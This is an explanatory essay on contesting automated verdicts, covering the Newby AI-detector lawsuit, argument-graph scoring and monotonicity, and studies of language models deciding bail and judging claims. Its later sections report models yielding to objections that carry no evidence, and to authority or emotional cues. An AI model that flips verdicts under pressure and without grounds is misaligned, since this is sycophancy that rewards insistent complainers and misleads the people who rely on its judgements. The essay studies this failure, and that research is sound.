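# Contestability in automated judgement: how verdicts should respond to evidence, and how contesting can be abused

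## What it means to contest an automated verdict

An automated verdict is the output of a computer system that decides a question, such as whether a claim is true, whether an applicant gets a loan or how high an item ranks. Contesting a verdict means disputing the evidence, weights or reasoning behind it. A verdict is contestable if someone can do that and a sound challenge can change the result. European data protection law grants a right to contest some automated decisions. Lawyers, software designers and artificial intelligence researchers study how to build contestable systems, and they also have to account for manipulation, which means changing a verdict with misleading, selective or mass-produced input instead of better evidence.

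A recent dispute over a student essay shows what contesting involves. A professor at Adelphi University in New York ran a paper by Orion Newby, an undergraduate, through Turnitin, a commercial detector of plagiarism and AI-generated text. The software returned an AI score of 100%, according to the law firm Steptoe. Newby denied using AI. He had worked on the paper with tutors from a university programme for students with learning and neurological disorders, CBS News reports in *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. Tan and Cheong note in *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* that two other detectors rated the essay entirely human-written. Newby still received a zero, and he sued after a misconduct hearing ended in an official violation and his internal appeal failed.

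Judge Randy Sue Marber's ruling, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), went his way on 28 January. She called the university's finding, and its denial of his appeal, “without valid basis and devoid of reason”, as Newsday reported, and ordered the university to expunge his record. CBS News described the outcome as a finding that Newby did not use AI. The words that Newsday quotes are narrower than that. They concern the grounds of the university's decision, and a decision can lack a valid basis whoever wrote the essay. (People as well as software stood behind it: the lawsuit itself said that Adelphi relied on the detector only in part.)

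### Explanation and recourse

Newby could have asked for an explanation instead. If Turnitin had shown him which passages raised the score, he would have understood the accusation better, but it would still have stood. In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) argue that contesting a decision, unlike asking for an explanation, calls for a justification. A bank may explain a refused loan by saying that it took the applicant's age into account, but under anti-discrimination law this does not justify the refusal. The bank would have to show that its use of age follows from an acceptable policy, for instance that borrowers should finish repaying before they retire.

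Contesting a verdict also requires that the verdict can change in response. Most tools for explaining AI systems describe a decision after the fact and leave the reasoning unchanged. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes systems that recompute the verdict whenever a user edits, adds or attacks an argument. In its example, a program recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. If a physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, the recommendation may change to advice to avoid the drug.

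Explanations are still necessary. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) recounts how the Houston school district used a statistical system called EVAAS to evaluate teachers and terminate some of their contracts. The company that designed it withheld the source code and methodology as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that this violated their right to due process, because they had too little information to “meaningfully challenge” the terminations. The teachers may have had excellent grounds for objecting to their scores, but they had no way of finding out.

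Recourse means changing one's own situation to get a better verdict, while accepting that the first verdict was correct. For Newby, it would have meant rewriting his sentences until the detector passed them. That might have saved his next essay, but the record of fraud on this one would have remained. Much research on explaining AI aims at recourse, by computing which changes a person could make to reverse a decision. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, object that these methods ignore the possibility that the decision is wrong, for example because the data behind it are incorrect or incomplete.

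### What contesting requires

Leofante and colleagues list four requirements: explanations from the system, grounds from the person contesting, a way for the two to interact, and the system's ability to redress any issue that a challenge successfully raises. Their example is a small set of lending rules. An applicant who has a job and has taken no career breaks counts as continuously employed. Continuously employed applicants get the loan, and everyone else is refused.

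If a bank tells an applicant who took parental leave only that career breaks counted against her, she can offer evidence about the breaks. If it shows her the chain of rules, she can make a stronger challenge by objecting to the reasoning itself, on the grounds that the definition of continuous employment is biased against people who take parental leave. Redress would then mean revising that rule to allow exceptions. The kind of explanation given therefore limits the kind of challenge people can make. Similarly, a text classifier that highlights the words responsible for its label shows the user which words mattered but not how those words led to the label.

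Dignum and colleagues give an open-ended list of grounds for contesting a verdict, including factual errors (the bank believes the applicant is unemployed, but she has an employment record), misapplied categories (the bank counts her adult children as dependants) and inconsistency with a similar applicant who got the loan. Leofante and colleagues set aside disputes about a single input as trivial, since correcting one leaves the model unchanged. The broader usage seems better because, to the person refused, a verdict based on a wrong fact is as wrong as one based on a bad rule, and somebody still has to accept the correction and run the case again.

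The importance of interaction is clearest when it is missing. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed against a platform's decision about their content. Some of them said the platform had told them they could appeal but not how, and others never got a reply. Another 245 had not appealed, in some cases because they expected no response. Adelphi provided more interaction, through a hearing and an internal appeal. Newby also had grounds, but on the judge's account of the denied appeal he lacked redress, which a court had to supply. The law firm LCW concludes from the case that an appeal should be meaningful and should go to someone who took no part in the original decision.

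Leofante and colleagues also sort the existing research by what a challenge disputes, who brings it, and what method they use. The same three distinctions apply to any challenge.

- **What.** A challenge may dispute a single output, the reasoning that led to it, or the model as a whole. Some researchers add the training data, the training procedure and the general design.
- **Who.** The obvious contester is the person whom the decision affects. Others have proposed representatives, groups acting together as in a class action, subject experts and regulators. All the work that Leofante and colleagues found assumes that the contester is human, though they see no reason why another machine could not do it.
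- **By what method.** Proposals run from involving affected people in the design, through keeping logs of what the system did, to explanations that a user can correct. *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, as *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) puts its own thesis, works only if the means of contesting are a requirement at every stage of a system's life and not an afterthought.

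### Argument graphs and how they produce a verdict

Leofante and colleagues favour a method from computational argumentation, a field that represents information as arguments for and against one another. Its basic object is the argument graph, which the papers call a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). In this graph, support and attack links connect the arguments. Each argument has a starting score, or base score, which is its strength from 0 to 1 before its supporters and attackers are taken into account. Its final strength is its strength afterwards.

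Take the claim that Newby wrote his essay himself. The ratings from the two other detectors support it, and the Turnitin score attacks it. Somebody might object to the Turnitin argument that AI detectors are unreliable, as some educators told CBS News. This objection helps the claim because it attacks an attacker. In general, an argument is pro if its path to the claim crosses an even number of attacks (including zero) and con if the number is odd. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition for tree-shaped graphs, where every argument has exactly one path to the claim and so cannot be both pro and con. But the objection about unreliable detectors applies equally to the two whose ratings support the claim. Because each argument can have only one path, a fair-minded user has to enter the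 objection a second time, against the supporting argument, and that copy is con.

A rule then turns base scores into final strengths. Freedman and colleagues use one called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), which Antonio Rago and others published in 2016. It starts from the outermost arguments, whose final strength is just their base score, and works inward. For an argument with base score b, supporters of final strength s₁, …, sₘ and attackers of final strength a₁, …, aₙ:

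- Combined support: S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₘ), or 0 if there are no supporters.
- Combined attack: A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ), or 0 if there are no attackers.
- If S ≥ A, final strength = b + (1 − b)(S − A).
- If A > S, final strength = b − b(A − S).

An argument's score moves from its base score a fifth of the way to 1 when support exceeds attack by 0.2, and a fifth of the way to 0 when attack exceeds support by 0.2.

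The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody scored the real dispute this way. The claim has a neutral base score of 0.5, the two favourable detectors count as a single supporter of strength 0.7, and the Turnitin argument attacks the claim with strength 0.9. Attack exceeds support by 0.2, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. Freedman and colleagues count a claim as true if its final strength is above 0.5, so the verdict is false. If Newby gets the strength of the Turnitin argument reduced to 0.6, support exceeds attack by 0.1, the claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the verdict is true.

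Newby could make that cut in three ways. He could dispute the base score directly. He could leave it at 0.9 and attach an objection of strength one third, which lowers the Turnitin argument to 0.9 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.6. Or he could dispute the link. Some versions of the rule, including the one in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), give each link a weight from 0 to 1 and multiply the argument's strength by it. When every weight is 1, they reduce to the rule above. A link weight of two thirds also brings 0.9 down to 0.6, but it expresses a different complaint. Newby can grant that Turnitin returned a score of 100% while denying that the score is much evidence of who wrote the essay.

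The verdict also depends on the claim's base score. At 0.5, the stronger side wins, and an exact tie makes the verdict false. At 0.8, the original attack would leave the claim at 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64, which is still true. Whoever sets the base score decides how much an accuser must prove, and that choice is as open to dispute as any argument in the graph. The cut-offs are also a choice. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) uses two, and any strength between them gets a verdict of "uncertain". If the cut-offs were 0.35 and 0.65, for example, both 0.40 and 0.55 would count as uncertain, so Newby's successful challenge would not change the verdict.

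### Monotonicity

Weakening the attacker raised the claim, as it surely should. Monotonicity is the general requirement that, all else equal, strengthening support never moves a verdict against the supported side, and strengthening opposition never moves it in that side's favour. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (2018) states the condition for a single argument, which must end up at least as strong as before if its attackers weaken or disappear, or if its supporters grow stronger or more numerous. DF-QuAD's formulas meet this condition. A stronger supporter never lowers S, and a higher S never lowers final strength. Likewise, a stronger attacker never lowers A, and a higher A never raises final strength. When an argument is further from the claim, each attack link on the path between them reverses the direction of its effect, which is why the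 definition of pro and con counts attacks.

Monotonicity is a weak requirement, because “at least as strong” allows a sound challenge to change nothing. Suppose a claim has two attackers, each of strength 1, and their combined attack is also 1. If someone completely refutes one attacker, its strength drops to 0, but the combined attack is still 1 and the claim is no stronger than before. A system that gave the same answer whatever the evidence would also satisfy monotonicity, so contestability must require something more. Monotonicity also applies only when “all else is equal”. If a language model supplies the scores, and new evidence leads it to rescore the old arguments as well, that condition fails, and a monotonic formula guarantees nothing about the system as a whole.

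Logicians use “monotonic” in a different sense, in which adding premises never removes a conclusion. Argument graphs are not monotonic in that sense. With only the supporting argument, Newby's claim has a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 and is judged true. Adding the Turnitin argument lowers it to 0.40, so the claim is no longer judged true. This drop is consistent with monotonicity in the sense used for argument graphs, which allows stronger opposition to weaken a claim.

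Monotonicity assures both people with honest complaints and manipulators that better evidence will not backfire. Anyone who knows that a system is monotonic knows in which direction each argument moves the verdict. If they can also inspect the scores and the rule, as contestability seems to require, they know how much a score has to change to alter the verdict. In the example, the score of the Turnitin argument has to fall below 0.7 or that of the support has to rise above 0.9. The formula treats a correction and a convenient falsehood the same way if they have the same score.

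Newby can flip the verdict without entering anything false. Suppose he enters the two favourable detectors as separate arguments of 0.7 each. Combined support becomes 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, which raises the claim to 0.505 and flips the verdict, even with the Turnitin argument still at 0.9. This is a fair way to count the detectors if they work by different methods and make different mistakes, but it counts the same evidence twice if one is more or less a copy of the other. The rule treats both cases the same way, so a determined person can keep adding copies.

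Giving up monotonicity would be a poor defence, because honest challengers would then have to fear that good evidence might hurt them. The usual alternative is to control the input, either through permissioned contribution, which lets only admitted people add to or dispute the grounds of a verdict, or through trust weighting, which counts a contribution more or less according to its author's record. Both raise the question of whom to admit. Requiring contributors to be disinterested is a doubtful test, since it would have excluded Newby from his own case. Australian administrative law does almost the opposite. According to Lyons and colleagues, a person generally needs standing to appeal, for instance by having been affected by the decision, and the people a decision affects have the most to gain from changing it.

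## A language model deciding bail, and what happens when the record gets worse

A language model that reads a case file and answers yes or no has no formula like DF-QuAD's that could be used to prove its verdicts move in the right direction when the evidence changes. The practical way to check is to test the model on many cases, as *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) did with bail decisions.

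Consistency checks can find a system's mistakes even when nobody knows the right answers. Bail decisions have this problem because a defendant who stays in jail can't show whether he would have committed another crime if released. But the right answers to related questions constrain each other. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A consistency check pairs a relation between inputs (a team can't win without surviving the group stage) with a relation that must then hold between the correct answers (the second probability is at least as high as the first). If the model's answers break the second relation, at least one answer is wrong.

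Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. An overview, *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), collects 191 such relations from research on language processing, some as simple as requiring the same answer to a rephrased input.

### The paired cases

The records came from data that the news organisation ProPublica gathered to investigate bias in COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Each description gave the defendant's sex and age, the current charge, whether it was a felony or a misdemeanour, the number of prior convictions, and any juvenile charges.

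Fluri and colleagues wrote ten altered records for each of 1,560 defendants, five milder than the original and five worse. Each version changed one or two of four things: the current charge (such as a small theft in place of a murder), the number of prior crimes, the number of juvenile misdemeanours and the number of juvenile felonies. Sex and age stayed the same. A worse record should never turn a refusal of bail into a grant, and a milder one should never turn a grant into a refusal. The model sometimes answered that it was undecided, which the researchers placed between yes and no.

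They also changed the question. Earlier experiments with these data asked whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. The researchers thought it conceivable, if unlikely, that beyond some number of crimes one more would make reoffending less probable, in which case a falling prediction would be no mistake. They asked instead whether the defendant should get bail, since favouring the worse record would then be unfair whatever the statistics showed. (They tried the original question too, and found similar inconsistencies.)

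The reported results are for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model queried in the spring of 2023. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, the model's answers moved in the wrong direction for 78 of the 1,560 defendants, or 5%. At 0.5, they did so for 21 defendants.

The main text of the paper describes all 78 as refusals that changed when the record got worse. According to the appendix, however, the 78 include every move in the wrong direction, such as from a refusal to "undecided", and only ten were outright reversals. In three of those, the model refused bail and then granted it on a worse record, which fits the abstract's example of an AI judge that granted bail only after the researchers added a felony. In the other seven, the model granted bail and then refused it on a milder record. The abstract's example therefore seems genuine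 but rare, occurring with about one defendant in 500.

The 5% figure can overstate how often the model failed, because a defendant counted as a failure if any of his altered versions went wrong. If each of the 78 defendants had a single failure, only 0.5% of the 15,600 comparisons failed. But the task was unusually easy. A real court file is much messier than a list of prior convictions, and Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model did well because each case consisted of only a few facts, to which it could apply simple rules. When they asked for forecasts of quantities that can only move one way over time, such as the number of people who will have climbed Everest by a given year, the same model strongly violated monotonicity on 42% of the questions, and GPT-4 did on 16%.

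### What a violation proves

Suppose the model refuses a defendant bail but grants it once someone adds a felony to his record. The correct decisions might be to grant bail both times, to refuse it both times, or to grant it on the original record and refuse it on the worse one. The rule excludes only the combination the model produced, so we know the model made at least one mistake even if we don't know which of the other three combinations is right.

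This helps the defendant less than it might seem. If bail should have been refused both times, his own refusal was correct and the model's mistake was in the made-up case. Freiesleben, Meding and König make this point in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) about explanation tools that show in which direction each fact pushes a prediction. If a direction is wrong, the model must err somewhere near the person's case, but that isn't enough to overturn the decision. Such evidence seems to me much more useful to a court deciding whether to use the model at all, though it also gives the defendant a decent reason to ask a human to look again.

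The second argument for monotonicity is about fairness. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) calls consistency of treatment a canonical criterion of procedural justice, and adds that arbitrariness becomes morally significant when a single system makes decisions at scale. An erratic model could be used in every court in the country, and so harm far more people than one erratic judge.

Other programs trained on the COMPAS data show this kind of arbitrariness. In an example from *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023), three past felonies added 0.37 to a defendant's risk score, while one felony and one misdemeanour added 0.65. A defendant with the less serious record could fairly ask why it raised his score more than three felonies would have.

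Monotonicity also protects people who correct the record. Seven of the defendants got bail on their original record but lost it on a milder one. If one of the felonies on such a defendant's original record belonged to another man of the same name, his lawyer could prove the mistake, but he would then lose bail. A system like that punishes people for correcting errors, which is what they are supposed to do when they contest a verdict. Monotonicity has justified exceptions, such as when witnesses are suspiciously unanimous, but having fewer felonies is not one of them.

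### Newer models

GPT-3.5-turbo is now an old model. Tests from 2026 suggest that its successors usually shift their verdicts in the right direction when the evidence changes, but those tests concern everyday scenes and patients, not bail.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, used short descriptions of scenes, each paired with a statement that might be true of it. For each statement, people had labelled one extra sentence as strengthening it and another as weakening it. For example, if the ground is wet and passers-by carry umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Jhang asked language models, in separate queries, how probable the statement was with and without the extra sentence. Across 15 configurations, including OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5.5 and Google's gemini-3.8-flash, the estimates moved in the labelled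 direction by an average of 16 to 29 points.

Jhang also tested the effect of putting the words "Someone said that" in front of the extra sentence. In 13 of the 15 configurations, this reduced the average movement by 2 to 9 points, which is reasonable because hearsay deserves less weight. But an average can hide individual reversals, and in the seven configurations of the original study and its first extension, the added words made reversals more common. Giving hearsay less weight doesn't justify this, since weak evidence for a statement is still evidence for it. Some of the reversals may be due to errors in the labels, however. When Jhang judged 20 similar sentences without seeing their labels, three of the judgements differed from the labels.

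In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) tested something closer to a professional decision. They gave intensive-care records to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked how likely each patient was to need a ventilator within 24 hours. They then made the breathing measurements worse or better, at three strengths, in 4,545 cases. Worse measurements raised the estimated risk in 97.3% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the strength. Better measurements lowered it in only 86.8% to 91.9%. In the remaining cases, roughly one in ten, the estimate either stayed the same or rose, but these figures do not separate the two.

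The strongest bad news also moved the estimate further, adding 45 points on average, while the matching good news took off 26. Part of the gap arises because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, but moderate and strong bad news still had the larger effect after Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this. A system with this bias can still satisfy monotonicity, which constrains only the direction of movement, but an applicant would have to bring more evidence than his opponent to move the verdict equally far.

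It is also weak evidence of accuracy. Qwen3-8B nearly always moved its risk estimate in the right direction when a record was altered, but its estimates on the unaltered records were barely better than guessing. They scored 0.545 on a scale where 0.5 is what guessing would achieve and 1 means that the model always gives a higher risk to a patient who will need the ventilator than to one who will not.

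Models sometimes recognise which way new evidence points but do not act on it. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for conclusions that later information can defeat, found that several models correctly labelled new evidence as weakening a conclusion and, in the same turn, answered that the conclusion still followed. Monotonicity permits this too, but it may be the more frustrating failure for someone trying to contest a verdict.

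Random variation complicates all these tests. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), a study of models as criminal judges, points out that models may answer identical questions differently even at temperature zero. A single reversal could therefore be an accident. Fluri and colleagues checked for this in their forecasting experiments by asking the same questions repeatedly, and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations on rephrased questions. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) corrects for chance within its measure. It describes situations of increasing severity and records how often a model gives a certain response at each level. It then divides the net change from the first level to the last by the total movement up and down between levels. With invented rates of 10%, 40%, 30% and 60%, the net change is 50 points and the total movement is 70, which gives 0.71.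 A series that never turned back would score 1. Before dividing, the measure reduces the total by the amount of back-and-forth that chance alone would produce. If that were 10 points, the score would rise to 50/60, or 0.83.

### Why a prompt gives no guarantee

An instruction that a worse record must never help the defendant is hard for the model to follow, because this rule, called monotonicity, compares two cases and the model decides one at a time. When it reads a file with three felonies, it has no access to the answer it would have given to the same file with two. It also computes each answer afresh from the whole text, so a new fact can change the weight of everything else in the file.

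Some instructions help with the specific problem they address. To get models to give an event and its opposite probabilities that added up to 1, Fluri and colleagues told them to consider both questions before answering either. GPT-4's strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its strong violations on rephrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Fluri and colleagues did not try prompting for monotonicity. Zeng and Zhang told their model to look at the current evidence first, and in another version warned it against sticking too closely to its previous estimate, but neither instruction made its updating reliable. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models deciding whether to convict departed from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, even when the prompt told them to follow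 it.

A better prompt might lower all of these rates, but that result would cover only the cases tested. It would give little assurance to a defendant whose file resembles none of them.

Asking a model for written reasons doesn't ensure that its verdict follows from them. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models listed the evidence for and against a claim before judging it. For the claims studied, the correct verdict was that the evidence conflicts. When models chose one side instead, their own lists usually contained evidence for the other. Even for the two models with the lowest rates, the lists contained such evidence in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37.

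Parts of the prompt that have nothing to do with the case can also shift the verdict. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave a model four worked examples before asking it to accept or reject answers. When three of the examples were acceptances, the model accepted 86% of the answers, compared with 56.5% for the human consensus. When three were rejections, it accepted 58%, so only the mostly accepting examples skewed its verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that more accurate models are less sensitive to the order of the material, but MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges it compared, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places.

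In ordinary software, a failed test leads the programmer to a line of code, but as *From Untestable to Testable* observes, the cause of a language model's failure may lie somewhere among billions of parameters. Designers who need a guarantee have to build the rule into how the system computes its verdict, which is feasible for a risk score with a few inputs. In *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?*, the score that satisfied the rule about felonies performed about as well as those that did not.

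### Objections without evidence

Monotonicity compares cases that differ only in the evidence and not in how hard the user pushes, so it doesn't cover a verdict that changes when the evidence stays the same. A system could respond correctly to every piece of evidence and still change its verdict for anyone who complained. Contestability therefore also requires that the verdict stay the same when an objection adds no grounds.

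Language models tend to agree with the user's view, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) describes them as easily persuaded to give up their first answers, even on multiple-choice questions with a definite solution.

It is hard to measure how readily a model changes its verdict when challenged. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) notes that one early study scored how often a model agreed with an opinion in a user's biography, but didn't get an answer from the model first, so it couldn't show whether the model had changed its verdict. Counting changed answers is better, but some first answers are wrong and ought to change. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) therefore reports both how often a correct answer becomes incorrect after a rebuttal and how often an incorrect one becomes correct. The support for the rebuttals was invented in both cases, so even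 a model that moved to the correct answer had been persuaded by false support.

*Not One Belief* (2026) separates two parts of an unsupported objection, the user's disagreement and the alternative answer the user names, and finds that for short factual questions the named answer accounts for almost all of the objection's effect. This suggests that a model can withstand a bare "you are wrong" on such questions. But a verdict on bail or cheating has only two possible values, so telling the system that it is wrong also names the alternative.

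People who have no new evidence often appeal to authority, numbers or feeling. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured how such cues affect models acting as judges. The figures below are changed verdicts per 100, beyond those that would change by chance.

| Model | Authority | Popularity | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 | 15 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 3 | 30 |
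| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 | 1 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 6 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35 | 5 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29 | 6 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26 | 3 | 35 |

The newer models have mostly stopped following the crowd, but authority sways them more than it swayed the two older models. I would not have guessed this, given how their abilities have generally improved. The cues were part of the material the models judged, so the figures don't measure how often a model gives in to an insistent user. Some of the changed verdicts may also have corrected mistakes. Still, about 30 extra changes in every 100 is a lot for cues of this kind.

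A model's estimate can also shift toward an earlier verdict that is presented as its own. Zeng and Zhang kept a patient's current evidence fixed and changed only the previous risk estimate shown to the model. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 points. A model that is shown its first verdict during an appeal is therefore hardly the uninvolved reviewer that LCW recommended after the Newby case. Removing the earlier verdict from the prompt before a review would be an easy precaution.

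The two tendencies have opposite effects, and it is hard to predict which will be stronger in a given case. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) gave simulated jurors emotional statements from defendants. It reports both early impressions that persist and statements that can help or hurt the defendant.

When a system yields to objections, people who complain get results whether or not they are right, which may make the system look admirably contestable. It would have cleared Newby on his bare denial, and a student who had cheated just as easily. It disadvantages people who accept the first verdict or don't expect a complaint to work, like some of the social media users in West's survey.

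## Unanimous witnesses, and when more support should lower confidence

Monotonicity is hard to dispute when the evidence is a list of convictions, but easier to dispute when it is witness testimony, because several witnesses can be wrong for the same reason. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) argue that one more witness against a suspect can make his guilt less probable. If they are right, a system that satisfies monotonicity will sometimes move its verdict towards guilt when it should move it away.

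### The police line-up

In a line-up, a witness sees the suspect among people the police do not suspect, and tries to pick out the culprit. Gunn and colleagues start from a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty and take their error rates from an experiment with a simulated crime. Witnesses missed the culprit 48% of the time when he was present, so in the model a witness picks a guilty suspect with probability 0.52. When the culprit was absent, 80% of witnesses picked somebody. If those picks fall at random among six people, a witness picks an innocent suspect with probability 0.133.

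In the model, 1% of line-ups also have a hidden failure that draws every witness towards the suspect, perhaps because he stands out from the others. Each witness in these line-ups picks him with probability 0.9, whether or not he is guilty.

Gunn and colleagues find that confidence starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Putting their figures into Bayes' rule gives a peak of about 94%. For thirteen witnesses, the number in the paper's opening example, it gives about 52%, hardly better than having no witnesses. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

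Simpler, invented numbers make the reason easier to see. Suppose that 1% of line-ups are rigged so that every witness picks the suspect. In a fair line-up, a witness picks a guilty suspect half the time and an innocent one 5% of the time. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, then after n unanimous identifications:

P(guilty) = (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5ⁿ) / (0.02 + 0.99 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ)

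| Unanimous witnesses | Probability of guilt | Probability that the line-up was rigged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Suppose two witnesses have picked the suspect. If he is innocent, the line-up was probably rigged, since two honest witnesses would rarely make the same mistake, and a third witness will pick him with probability 0.81. If he is guilty, the line-up was probably fair, and a third witness will pick him with probability 0.52. A third identification is therefore more likely if he is innocent, so it is evidence of innocence.

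For the same reason, a dissenting witness can raise the probability that the suspect is guilty. In the simple model, a rigged line-up never produces a dissenting witness, so if three witnesses pick the suspect and a fourth doesn't, the line-up must have been fair, and the probability of guilt rises from 0.93 to 0.998. With Gunn and colleagues' figures, it rises from 0.938 to 0.961, which is higher than unanimous witnesses can raise it. So monotonicity fails in both directions here, with support lowering the probability of guilt and opposition raising it.

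Gunn and colleagues see the same idea in a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges condemned him. They model a panel of 23 judges with error rates estimated for modern juries and a 1% chance of biased proceedings. On those figures, guilt is almost certain with 18 votes to condemn, about 79% probable with 22, and only 59% probable with 23. They credit those who made the rule with statistical intuition. But the Talmud passage they quote gives another reason, that the court must delay its sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. That sounds more like a rule about contesting, since a court with no dissenter may have nobody inclined to look for such points.

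Confidence falls only if honest witnesses often miss a guilty suspect. If they never missed one, a fair line-up with a guilty suspect would always produce unanimity, and in the simple model the probability of guilt would climb to 0.99 and stay there. For confidence to stay low, the failure must also make the identifications worthless. Gunn and colleagues use a similar example, testing where a Roman pot was made, to show that if the faulty test still gives a little information, confidence falls and later recovers as results accumulate. The 1% failure rate is also an assumption, though they suspect that anything lower is too optimistic.

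### When feeble support backfires

A single piece of evidence can also lower belief in the claim it supports if it is weak enough. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, psychologists at Brown University, called this the weak evidence effect in 2011. About a month before the 2010 American mid-term elections, they asked 98 people how likely the Republicans were to win the House of Representatives. One group read only that the elections were coming up. The other also read that a Republican in a close Colorado race had won the endorsement of the state's largest newspaper (wording given in Scharfenberg, 2011, *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''*).

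New Hampshire Public Radio's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013) reports that people who read about the endorsement rated a Republican win at 56.3 out of 100, against 64.8 for the other group, even though separate raters had judged the endorsement to favour a Republican win. Those who knew of the endorsement were also less likely to give up a certain $10 for a bet that paid $30 if the Republicans won. Brown University (2011) reports the same pattern for other predictions. For example, people thought it less likely that a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025 if they had just read about a $250 tax credit for buying one.

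According to the psychologists, people concentrate on the cause in front of them and forget the others. People asked only whether the Republicans will win think of the economy or the president's unpopularity, while people told about a Colorado newspaper's endorsement think about the newspaper. If so, the lower estimate was a mistake, because the endorsement didn't remove any of the other reasons to expect a Republican win.

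Readers of *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, an online discussion of the study, proposed a more charitable reading. People who make a claim usually give their best evidence for it, so weak evidence suggests that they have nothing stronger. The study's abstract reports that one of its five experiments ruled this out as the explanation of the effect. But the inference is sound in other settings.

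Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) explain in *Damned by Faint Praise* when more support should lower confidence. Suppose a teacher's reference for someone applying to study mathematics doesn't mention his mathematical ability. The omission should lower the reader's opinion of him if teachers are less likely to leave out ability for a good mathematician than for a poor one. With invented numbers, if they leave it out for 10% of good candidates and 60% of poor ones, a reader who started with a 50% chance that the candidate is good should lower it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6), or 14%. Praise for his punctuality would do little to offset that drop.

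They tested this on 95 students, who rated whether a fictional applicant called James should get a university place. A reference that described him only as punctual and smartly dressed lowered the ratings when it came from the teacher who had taught him mathematics throughout his A-levels, but had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who saw him once a term and could not be expected to know how good he was at mathematics. When the teacher praised his mathematics highly first, the same remark raised the ratings. The difference between teacher and tutor was fairly small and passed only a one-sided significance test, but the reversal after strong praise is hard to explain unless the students were reacting to what the first reference left out.

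Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, found a larger effect in a game. Five hidden sticks measured between 1 and 9 inches, and a contestant who could see them all earned a reward if the judge decided that their average length was above 5. The contestant revealed one stick. A 6-inch stick is slightly longer than average, but if it is the longest of the five, the other four are probably short. (For half the games the goal was a short average, and the lengths were reversed.)

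Before judging, the 723 participants said which stick they would expect a contestant to show from an example set. About two-thirds expected the strongest one. When these people saw weak evidence, their belief in the contestant's side fell to 34.7 out of 100, but among the rest it stayed at 50.1. Barnett and colleagues did not assign these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the game. Still, one would expect this result if people were reasoning about why the contestant showed them that stick.

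This can happen even when no one selects the evidence. Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, imagine a village museum that displays whatever evidence villagers have found of animals rumoured to live in a nearby forest. If an animal has no exhibits, it may have interested nobody. If it has dozens of blurry photographs but no clear one, it has interested many people, and one of them would probably have taken a clear photograph by now if the animal existed. Each extra blurry photograph therefore makes the animal's existence less likely.

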